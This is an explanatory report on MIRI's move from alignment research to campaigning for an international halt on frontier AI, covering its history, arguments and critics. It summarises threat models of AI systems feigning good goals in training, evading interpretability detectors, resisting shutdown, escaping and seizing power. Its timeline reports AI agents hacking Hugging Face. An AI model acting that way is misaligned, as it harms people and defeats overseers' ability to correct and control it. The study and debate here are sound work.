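# MIRI's turn from technical research to advocacy for an international halt on frontier AI

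## What is MIRI, and what does it want governments to do?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It wants the world's major governments to agree to stop progress toward artificial intelligence (AI) that is smarter than humans, and to let it resume only when people know how to build such AI safely. MIRI expects human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. If governments will not agree yet, MIRI wants them to prepare the means of stopping later, which it calls an "off switch". MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, and the organisation then spent most of two decades working on how to make it safe. In 2023 its leaders concluded that this research would not succeed in time.

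### The demand

MIRI set out the demand in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by its chief executive, Malo Bourgon. The *halt* he describes is an internationally enforced agreement to stop, with no end date. It would last until humanity understood these systems far better than it does now and had good grounds for trusting that understanding, and until developers could keep the systems away from malicious or careless people.

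A *pause* is more modest because it is temporary, conditional, or binding on only one company or country. In 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, promised to pause work on its models whenever its safety procedures fell behind their abilities. According to *Do not accept*, a campaign website that MIRI runs, Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, saying that stopping made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) acknowledges that a cautious developer can stop, but MIRI expects less cautious competitors to carry on, so it asks governments to act internationally.

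If governments lack the will to agree to a halt, Bourgon's update says they should build an off switch, meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide they must. This would require, for instance, knowing where the large computing centres are and having the legal power to close them. MIRI's technical governance team, which works on the design of such measures, combined the off switch and the halt in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The team compared four courses the world might take, including light regulation much like today's and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects. The team judged that every course except "Off Switch and Halt" carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. That judgement depends heavily on how likely one thinks a superintelligence would be to escape its makers' control.

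MIRI's public statements are less clear about how much would have to stop, because the wording has shifted. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in TIME magazine for a worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce AI models. By May 2024 MIRI's aim was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development, according to its *2024 Communications Strategy*. MIRI's *About* page goes further and calls for the world "to stop AI development altogether" until researchers have solved alignment. Read literally, that would also stop work on spam filters and software that reads hospital scans.

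The draft treaty is narrower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in capability while people keep using current, safe AI applications. It is the best guide to what MIRI would have governments sign, because it is the only one of these texts written as a set of rules. MIRI's more recent wording is close to it. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, a newsletter about its new channel for AI news, MIRI (2026) referred to a "global halt on frontier AI development" and reported an op-ed in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, that asked the US government to lead the effort.

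MIRI does not want a permanent ban. Bourgon wrote that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. But the wait could be very long, because MIRI can easily imagine alignment taking several generations of researchers. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, hold a stronger view than the organisation as a whole. They think humans at their present level of ability should not attempt alignment at all, and should instead find ways to make people smarter and leave the problem to those people.

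### The terms of the debate

MIRI's campaigns do not always define the words in their demand. Soon after *Do not accept* appeared in November 2026, rcc (2026), a user of the web forum LessWrong, objected in *rcc's Shortform* that neither the campaign's film nor its website defined superintelligence. rcc guessed that many viewers would confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general.

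*Superintelligence*, or ASI, is AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. None is known to exist, so examples have to come from narrower systems. MIRI's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, a program made by the company DeepMind to play the board game Go. In three days it went from no knowledge of Go to playing better than any human, without learning from human games. AlphaGo Zero could only play Go, but a superintelligence would have a similar lead over humans in science, business and war at once.

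MIRI does not give a date for the arrival of superintelligence, but writes in its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* that it would not be surprised if it came in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. Soares is gloomier. Asked on a podcast in October 2026 whether there was a better than even chance that humans would be gone within ten years, he said that was how it looked to him, according to Gioino's (2026) Fortune article, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

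*Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. This is difficult because engineers do not write a modern AI's behaviour line by line; they train it by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, which can produce behaviour they did not want. For example, companies train chatbots to give answers that human raters will score highly, and because people tend to like agreement and praise, the chatbots learn to flatter. Flattery from a chatbot is a nuisance, but MIRI believes that a similar gap between what the makers wanted and what they rewarded would be fatal in a superintelligence, because the system would be better at pursuing its unintended goal than anyone would be at stopping it.

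*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work to surpass them. OpenAI's GPT-4 was frontier AI when it came out in 2023. By September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, and a new model at GPT-4's level would no longer have counted. A halt on frontier AI is an attempt to stop developers from building more capable systems than those that already exist. Existing systems less capable than the frontier could stay in use.

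A *training run* is the computation that produces an AI model from data. For a language model, the computers repeatedly predict the next fragment of a text, compare the prediction with the real text, and slightly adjust the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the error. A *FLOP* is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying 3.1 by 0.7, and the total number of them measures the size of the run. Engineers use a rule of thumb for language models:

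total FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of text fragments in the training data)

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on a trillion fragments (10¹²) therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Computation on that scale needs many specialised chips, and a treaty can state a limit on it as a single number. But the amount of computation only loosely predicts what a model can do, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation.

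### Who leads it

MIRI is small, with 26 people listed on its *Team* page for spring 2026, not counting three outside directors. Its chief executive, Bourgon, is an engineer by training who joined in 2012, worked as a programme analyst and then as chief operating officer, and took over in October 2023, as MIRI was changing course. Bourgon also handles much of MIRI's contact with politicians. In December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the leader of the US Senate, and three other senators invited sixteen people, including Bourgon, to a forum on "doomsday scenarios". Stewart, who revived MIRI's newsletter in early 2024, called Bourgon's submission to that forum the best current account of MIRI's policy recommendations. The submission, *Written statement* (2023), still described MIRI to the senators as a research nonprofit that studied technical problems.

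Soares was chief executive before Bourgon and became president in the same reshuffle. A former Google software engineer, he joined in 2014 and was the main author of most of MIRI's mathematical research agenda. According to MIRI's *Our Team*, he is now central to setting its vision and strategy. He is also MIRI's busiest public speaker. Gioino quotes him as saying that nations should treat a rogue superintelligence as at least as serious as nuclear weapons, and that he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if their owners had a real chance of building one.

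Yudkowsky sits on MIRI's board with Soares, and Stewart describes him as a senior researcher. He has no management post, and his influence comes mostly from his writing. He identified the alignment problem that became MIRI's subject, wrote the 2023 article in TIME, and with Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which made MIRI's case to a general audience. A year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien reassessed the book's argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026).

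### From 2000 to 2012

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. "Singularity" was a common name for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. The founders wanted to reach it sooner because they assumed that a mind more intelligent than a human's would also be more moral.

Yudkowsky then studied how to give such a mind good values, and decided that the assumption was completely wrong. A system could be extremely capable and care about nothing that people care about. Around 2003 the institute turned to this problem, which it called "Friendly AI"; the word "alignment" came into use more than a decade later. MIRI's case for a halt still depends on Yudkowsky's conclusion. If intelligence did bring morality with it, a superintelligence would need no aligning, and delaying it would only lead to deaths that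 it could have prevented.

Hardly anyone else was working on the problem, so from about 2006 to 2012 the institute put most of its effort into finding people who might. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of blog posts on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI. They gave rise to LessWrong, which became the main meeting place of the "rationality community", a loose network of people who try to reason more accurately and who often worry about threats to humanity's survival. The institute also co-founded the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference on subjects such as AI, robotics and brain-computer interfaces. Through this outreach, it was looking for people who might do technical work, and it had little to ask of the voters and legislators it now tries to reach.

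That period ended with the 2012 summit. The institute sold the conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and took its present name. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Luke Muehlhauser, executive director from 2011 to 2015, with making the institute more professional and improving its standing with donors. Under him, it cut back on public outreach in favour of mathematics, a choice it reversed ten years later.

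### Main events, 2013 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI and concentrates on the mathematical foundations of alignment | MIRI |
| 2014 | Soares joins from Google | Gioino |
| 2017 | MIRI adds a second, engineering-heavy line of alignment research | MIRI |
| December 2020 | Soares writes that the 2017 research push has "largely failed" | MIRI |
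| March 2023 | Yudkowsky calls in TIME for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs | MIRI |
| May 2023 | The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI | *Do not accept* |
| 2023 | MIRI makes an international halt its main goal | MIRI |
| October 2023 | MIRI announces Bourgon as chief executive | MIRI |
| December 2023 | Bourgon takes part in the US Senate forum on doomsday scenarios | Stewart |
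| 2024 | MIRI starts its technical governance team | MIRI |
| May 2024 | MIRI publishes its communications strategy, with the objective "Shut it Down" | MIRI |
| May 2025 | The governance team publishes its comparison of four possible courses for the world | *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* |
| 16 September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Yudkowsky and colleagues |
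| October 2025 | The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, publishes its *Statement on Superintelligence* | *Do not accept* |
| Late 2025 | The governance team publishes its draft international agreement | MIRI |
| January 2026 | Representative Brad Sherman holds up the book in Congress | Yudkowsky and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its 2023 promise to pause | *Do not accept* |
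| March 2026 | MIRI publishes a study of ways to verify an agreement | *Do not accept* |
| April 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders hosts a forum on the existential threat of AI | MIRI |
| June 2026 | Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI | MIRI |
| July 2026 | About 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that act on their own, hack the AI platform Hugging Face | Gioino |
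| September 2026 | The researcher Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction | Gioino |
| November 2026 | MIRI launches the *Do not accept* campaign | rcc |

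## Why did MIRI's leaders lose faith in their technical research?

By the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders had given up on the project they had the most hope for, a largely secret attempt to find a new way to build AI that people could understand. They also thought little of other alignment research and believed that smarter-than-human AI might be only a few years away. They therefore concluded that anyone was unlikely to solve alignment in time. MIRI's failure is well documented, but it is weak evidence about other researchers' chances.

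### Agent foundations

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on *agent foundations*, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) explained that MIRI pursued this work for "deconfusion" and did not expect it to tell anyone directly how to build a safe AI. By deconfusion he meant being able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. In 1700, for example, even the best mathematicians were confused by questions such as why eight plus infinity is still infinity, but later mathematicians worked out better concepts that an ordinary student can now learn. MIRI wanted to clarify ideas like "goal" and "optimisation" in the same way before anyone had to rely on them in building a superintelligence.

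One of the main subjects of MIRI's technical research was an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. An AI acting in the real world runs on computers in that world, so events there can damage it. It is much smaller than the world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it, and its own decisions are among the things it has to predict. A Go program doesn't face these difficulties, because it is separate from the board, nothing that happens on the board can damage it, and the rules describe the game completely.

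The last of these causes trouble even in very simple cases. A standard example is the five-and-ten problem. A program has to choose between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note, and it wants as much money as possible. It has a full description of its situation, including its own code. It looks for a proof of what follows from each choice, and then makes the choice with the better result. Obviously it should take the ten. But consider this statement:

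*If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0.*

If the program found a proof of that statement, it would compare $5 with $0 and take the five, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in formal logic an "if" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, and the program does not take the ten. A proof of the statement would therefore make the statement true, and the program can prove this from its own code. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. So a proof of the absurd statement exists, and a program that finds it before any other proof takes the five dollars.

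Every step of the proof is valid. The problem lies in what "if I take the ten" means for a reasoner that can prove it won't. People manage by imagining that they take the ten and asking what would happen next, but that method is hard to turn into an exact rule for a machine that knows its own code. MIRI was still working on problems of this kind in 2020, when its researcher Scott Garrabrant published "Cartesian frames", a way of describing agents that does not assume a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings.

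The programme's best-known success is logical induction, a method of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Soares said that a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to do that, but he admitted that machine-learning researchers had no practical use for the method.

### The 2017 programme

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research, in which engineers would write software to test its ideas. Gradient descent, the method of adjusting a model's parameters during training, produces models that work, but nobody understands their inner workings well. MIRI wanted a different general method of optimisation that would be transparent from the start. It did not need to be as fast or as cheap to run as gradient descent, and Soares expected that most outsiders would see no practical use in it. MIRI also looked for parts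 of thinking that it could make transparent, and used software experiments to study some of the deeper alignment problems. The programmers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a language with close ties to mathematical logic.

MIRI hoped that this work would grow faster than agent foundations had, because it could now use good engineers from many backgrounds. Until then, only an unusual kind of mathematician had been able to speed up its research.

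Little more is public, because in 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. It worried that an insight into making AI understandable might also help someone make AI more powerful. Its researchers had noticed that this worry stopped them from following up ideas, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Writing up half-formed ideas for outsiders also took time. Soares expected the secrecy to make it harder to recruit, get criticism from other scientists and show donors that the work was worth paying for. The secrecy also means that outsiders cannot judge how close the project came to succeeding.

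Soares was optimistic in 2018, and wrote that none of the people involved expected the research to die out soon. By the end of 2019, MIRI felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares said the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. He and some others still had hope for the theory, but he thought the whole field was working to a deadline and that a project moving this slowly should be dropped in favor of one with a better chance.

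Lack of money does not seem to have been the main problem. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that year, more than it had planned, and skipped its winter fundraiser partly because donors had already given so much.

The verdict applied only to the 2017 project. MIRI kept its agent foundations team the same size through 2021 and 2022, although it did not try to expand it. But Soares and Yudkowsky had no better project. They had been pessimistic about most other people's alignment proposals before their own project failed, and MIRI wrote that they remained so afterwards.

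### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the announcement as "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky meant the forecast seriously, and the paper notes that his pessimism has not changed since.

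The post went further than the 2020 verdict because it covered everyone working on alignment. Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew it hadn't. He thought the schemes of Paul Christiano, one of the best-known alignment researchers, had no chance of working. He also expected little from Chris Olah's work on seeing what happens inside AI models. He thought that, at best, it would let somebody warn a company that its system might be plotting against it, but the company would not know how to build one that wasn't.

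He told people to measure their work by how much it raised the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, a measure he called dignity. If the chance of survival is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). Raising the chance from one in a thousand to two in a thousand roughly doubles the odds, and so does raising it from a third to a half. The two improvements are worth about the same on this scale, so a person who thinks the situation almost hopeless still has a reason to keep working.

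Some readers found MIRI's message demoralising. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, granted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. But it called the talk of dying depressing and doubted that it would help anyone improve those odds. ("Outs" are the cards that could still rescue a losing hand.) In 2024, a commenter on MIRI's strategy update wrote that by "giving up" MIRI had demoralised young people who might have gone on to solve the problem. Another had also found it demoralising, but meant to carry on and did not blame MIRI for stopping after a serious attempt.

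### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky set out his reasons two months later in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points that MIRI has since republished in revised form. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of what human minds can do, though the essay is mostly about systems well beyond that level. As a standard for alignment, Yudkowsky would have settled for a powerful system with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought researchers were not on course to achieve even that.

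Yudkowsky's argument starts from the claim that alignment has to work the first time a system is capable enough to kill everyone. Engineers normally learn by building things that fail and then fixing them, but if the makers of such a system have got its goals wrong, nobody will be left to fix it. He expected that people would solve the problem if they had a century and could retry as often as they liked.

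He argued that they would not have a century, because chips are everywhere and better methods keep spreading. Two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to. If all the big developers held back together, that would only delay the danger, unless progress in both chips and software stopped completely worldwide. In 2022 he mentioned such a halt as a condition that nobody was going to meet, but it is close to what MIRI now asks for.

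Yudkowsky agreed that people can learn from practising on weaker systems, but he did not think that good behaviour in a weak system would last as the system became more capable. Developers can only train a system in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, and then have to hope that what it learned will still hold when it can do things it never could before, such as escaping from their computers. A system with good goals and one only pretending to have them will both behave well in training and get the same reward.

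His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans only to pass on their genes, but they came to want things that had usually led to that, including sex, rather than the result itself. Once they were clever enough to invent contraception, they could have sex without having children. Their intelligence carried over to new situations so well that they reached the Moon, but the goal they were "trained" for did not carry over.

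Yudkowsky thinks that this would happen with AI too, because training corrects false beliefs about the world, which lead to bad predictions, but may not correct bad goals. If a goal leads to good behaviour in every training test and terrible behaviour elsewhere, nothing in training shows that anything is wrong.

Developers could avoid these problems if they could inspect a system's goals, but a model is an enormous collection of numbers, and nobody could tell from them whether it was planning to kill people. Yudkowsky thought better tools for interpreting the numbers would help less than people hoped. If researchers found a murderous plan in a medium-strength system, they still would not know how to build a strong one without such a plan. If they trained the system until their detector stopped finding bad thoughts, its thoughts would improve somewhat, but it would also develop bad thoughts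 that the detector could not find.

A last hope is to build an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off even if its goals are wrong, a property researchers call *corrigibility*. MIRI had tried to describe such an agent mathematically. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve much afterwards. If its designers make shutdown attractive enough to cancel that reason, they may give it a reason to get itself shut down. MIRI found no coherent formula that avoided both problems.

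The other steps in the argument depend on the claim about practising on weaker systems. If weaker systems teach researchers enough, they will not be guessing on the first critical attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the argument in their 2025 book, and Kraus objects that they never make clear why there should be a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs too powerful for humanity to survive.

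### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered within weeks, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Soares had named him in 2018 as a top-tier researcher working directly on the core problem. His reply opens with a long list of agreements with Yudkowsky. He thought there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and permanently take power from humanity. He also agreed that companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures would not force them to solve it.

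But he thought Yudkowsky was conflating two claims. Alignment has to work on the first critical try, but that doesn't mean researchers can learn little about it from experiments and failures before then. For example, they can build small models of the ways alignment fails, and study how an AI might come to deceive its makers long before one can do so with fatal results.

Christiano also doubted that developers would ever need good behaviour to persist through a great leap in intelligence, because they would keep training their systems as the systems gradually improved. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison than evolution, which nobody was steering. If people had been bred for friendliness and for accepting correction, he thought they would quite likely have both qualities across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of these friendly people then carefully continued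 the breeding, he thought the process might break down only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

Christiano also expected AI systems that could suggest and criticise ideas to speed up alignment research before any system was catastrophically dangerous. He thought people could use these systems' suggestions because checking an answer is usually much easier than finding one. Yudkowsky had denied that people could check the work of a system smarter than themselves. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces much of the dispute to the related question of how hard it would be to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people.

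Christiano acknowledged that he stated most of these disagreements without arguing for them, and he thought the breeding would eventually fail. He also thought that being able to push ahead without solving alignment made the problem vastly harder for institutions, even if it did not make the science much harder. His reply gives good reason to doubt that failure is nearly certain, but much less reason to expect that companies will do the necessary work before they build something dangerous.

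### Does MIRI's failure show that nobody can succeed?

MIRI came to believe that its own research had failed, that other people's research missed the real problem, and that nobody could solve it in time. These claims are easy to conflate, but MIRI had different evidence for each.

MIRI based its conclusion that its research had failed on the judgement of the people who ran the project, who had good reason to want it to work. Few outsiders dispute their judgement.

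MIRI's judgement that other researchers were failing rested mostly on Yudkowsky's and Soares's reading of their work. In *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky complained that almost everyone in AI safety picked problems on which they could appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that another billion dollars would produce mostly noise. MIRI wrote in 2024 that most of the field either worked on something other than the core difficulties or assumed them away. Christiano partly agreed. He too thought that many projects made no progress on the key difficulties and that people drifted towards whatever was easiest to work on. But he thought Yudkowsky had not engaged with the strongest proposals and knew little about current research on reading models' inner workings. Yudkowsky also held that the field could not recognise real progress if it happened. That makes his verdict hard to test, because on his view any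 success that other researchers report might also be noise.

The claim that nobody can succeed in time depends on how long is left before AGI and how long the work will take. MIRI had rough estimates of the time left. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, from November 2021, Yudkowsky said that he would not be all that shocked to learn that some group was on the brink of AGI, though it might take ten or twenty years. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one person at 52. MIRI had no comparable figure for how long alignment would take, only its own lack of progress and a set of arguments that the problem was very hard.

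MIRI's lack of progress is weak evidence about how long other people would need. Of the three explanations Soares had offered for the failure of the 2017 project, only the difficulty of the subject would also hold back other groups. If MIRI carried out the project badly or started from a mistaken theory, another group might do better. The project was also an attempt to replace gradient descent, so its failure is not much evidence about whether people can align systems that gradient descent has produced. Christiano argued more bluntly that society had put very little effort into alignment and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. He therefore did not take its failure to find a formula for corrigibility as much evidence that corrigibility was unworkable.

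A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update argued that hardly anyone had really tried to solve alignment. The commenter estimated that only ten to twenty people had come up with original approaches, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. The commenter compared this to physics in the late nineteenth century, when physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity, but it was Einstein who took the final step, which to most people seemed to come from nowhere. The commenter thought alignment might be solved in the same way, within ten years or perhaps much sooner, if more people worked on it from different starting points.

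This is a good answer to anyone who thinks slow progress proves a problem hopeless, but it is less reassuring about the deadline. Einstein, Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, so citing them leaves out the problems that stayed unsolved for centuries. The physicists who believed in the ether could also be wrong for decades without serious harm. The commenter's ten years is about the median time MIRI's researchers expected to have left, so even on this hopeful view the breakthrough might come too late.

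MIRI's evidence supports the view that alignment may well not be solved in time, but not the near-certainty that Yudkowsky expressed in 2022. Whether the difference matters for policy depends on how much risk one will accept. Another commenter on the update had been arguing with MIRI since 2011. This person thought MIRI was overconfident then that it could solve alignment quickly, and was overconfident now that alignment was very hard. The commenter still put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about one half, counting the loss of most of the future's value as a disaster, and thought that was more than enough to justify something like a pause. A reader who defended MIRI in the same discussion, however, would have been much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

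## Why did MIRI choose politics in 2023?

MIRI turned to politics because it had come to think that an international halt, though unlikely, was slightly more likely than solving alignment in time. It had already lost hope in its own research and in most other people's. In 2023 it also changed its mind about governments and the public, who took warnings about AI more seriously than it had expected. Stewart (2024), in *April 2024 Newsletter*, said MIRI was more hopeful about an agreement, but only "relatively speaking", and MIRI's leaders still expected to fail.

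### From a technical plan to a treaty

Solving alignment would not have been enough, because after a careful company built an aligned superintelligence, a careless one could still build a misaligned one. For years MIRI hoped that the technical solution would solve this problem too, since whoever built the first powerful, aligned AI could use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A treaty might stop them without such an AI, but agreeing on one and enforcing it seemed so obviously difficult that MIRI had much more hope in the technical route until 2023, as it explained in its January 2024 strategy update.

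Yudkowsky saw little hope in either when he appeared on Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency, in February 2023. He told the hosts that international agreement on AI would be much harder to reach than agreement on nuclear weapons. When they asked what a worried listener should do, he had no good answer. The interview was still better received than MIRI had expected. Friends were also telling Yudkowsky that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might kill everyone, they tended to reply that perhaps nobody should build it. In his article for TIME the next month, he called this reaction saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to make the industry take the problem seriously. MIRI had aimed its outreach at people who might do technical work, so it had little experience of how anyone else would react.

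ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, and made it seem more plausible that someone could build an AI able to destroy the world with few or no further advances in method. If so, there was less time left for research. ChatGPT had also got people talking about AI, and MIRI thought that officials could now discuss human extinction without embarrassment.

MIRI's staff poll in autumn 2023 gave a median of nine years to AGI and a mean of 14.6. Nine years is very short for a scientific problem that might take generations, and it is also short for diplomacy. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first atomic bombs, so MIRI was counting on governments to move much faster this time.

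MIRI also thought that the public warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, had been pivotal. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. This was good evidence that the worry had become respectable. But the statement did not mention a halt, and the three companies went on building more capable systems, so it was weak evidence of support for one.

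### The TIME article

Yudkowsky's article appeared on 29 March 2023, just after an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought this was better than nothing but did not sign, because he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wrote that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years, and that nobody had a plan that six more months would make workable.

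He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips that train AI models, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computation anyone could use for training and lower the cap over the years as training methods improved. He might have allowed AI trained purely on problems in biology, but would have given up that exception if it complicated matters at all.

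His passage on enforcement caused an outcry. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other governments should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of such an exchange to prevent large training runs. These positions follow from his premise that one training run anywhere could kill everyone, because a moratorium would then give no protection if a country could escape it by refusing to sign.

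Some critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence, and others of proposing nuclear strikes on countries that would not join the halt. He answered them in two notes over the next two days. He told the first group that every law and every effective treaty ultimately rests on force. He said he had been frank about what the policy could require so that honest opponents could argue that it was too much. He also distinguished lawful from unlawful force and warned that blurring the two might encourage terrorism. He told the second group that he had meant conventional strikes, even on a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate, and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense. He wanted governments to announce the threat well in advance because he thought both world wars had started because it was unclear what countries would fight over.

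He accepted that attacking a country that had never signed the treaty would be extraordinary, since most treaties bind only their members. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor.

People who shared his fear of AI also argued about the passage, including in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a thread on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. One commenter objected that talk of a treaty "with teeth" obscured Yudkowsky's proposal to attack countries whether or not they had joined. A defender answered that a country that flagrantly ignored the ban on biological weapons might also face military action, after diplomacy and sanctions had failed. Another pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 without starting a war. The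 reply was that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia.

Much of the disagreement depended on how likely people thought disaster was. One critic said the plan made sense for Yudkowsky, who seemed to put the chance of doom above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, disagreed, and thought even a 15% risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of AGI than of nuclear war. The critic then asked how likely a large nuclear war would be if the United States bombed a Chinese data centre, and how much of the risk from AI the strategy would remove. Those are the right questions, because a high risk from AI does not justify a strike that would do little to reduce it. Yudkowsky's article gives no estimate for either question.

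A MIRI employee who had helped edit the draft later called the wording about airstrikes a mistake. The employee said MIRI had not foreseen how readers would take it and would probably have made the meaning clearer if it had. MIRI did not, however, withdraw the idea that governments might have to use force.

The article was still TIME's most visited page for a week, according to MIRI. In the survey *AI X-risk in the News*, participants estimated the chance of human extinction before and after seeing one of several news items. Yudkowsky's article raised the average estimate most. A contributor to the effective altruism thread showed it to four friends who did not work on AI. One could not see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought it made sense to slow down drastically because experts took the possibility seriously. Another found the danger intuitive but thought the article was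 overwrought.

The White House was less impressed. At a briefing on 30 March, a reporter read out the line that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She and others in the room laughed, according to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), and she answered that the administration had a comprehensive process in place.

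Yudkowsky did not expect governments to do what he asked. He wrote in his second note that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options because he doubted that this option really existed, and that he still expected everyone to die. He published the proposal in case a lot of people one day decided they did not want to die.

### The Senate forum

About eight months after the laughter in the briefing room, Schumer opened the Senate forum on doomsday scenarios by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to disaster. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of the year. MIRI had already announced in October that research was no longer its top priority, so the forum cannot have caused the change of strategy.

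*Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) gave the senators a more diplomatic version of what Yudkowsky had demanded in TIME. Bourgon wanted the United States to lead a coalition that would not build smarter-than-human AI, or let anyone else build it, until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. He proposed using export controls to deny outsiders advanced chips, whereas Yudkowsky had threatened them with airstrikes. He also suggested that Congress look into an alliance that would confine all frontier AI hardware to a limited number of monitored clusters, with the same rules for every member and no exemption for armed forces.

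His other proposals were steps Congress could take immediately. It could set up a registry of advanced chips that recorded their location, owner, purpose and the size of the cluster they belonged to. It could fund research into how to check whether a computing cluster was being used to develop AI. It could also require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the government's new AI Safety Institute, which could be given the power to stop a project in an emergency. A legislator could support any of these without believing that extinction was likely, and together they would form much of the off switch that was MIRI's second choice.

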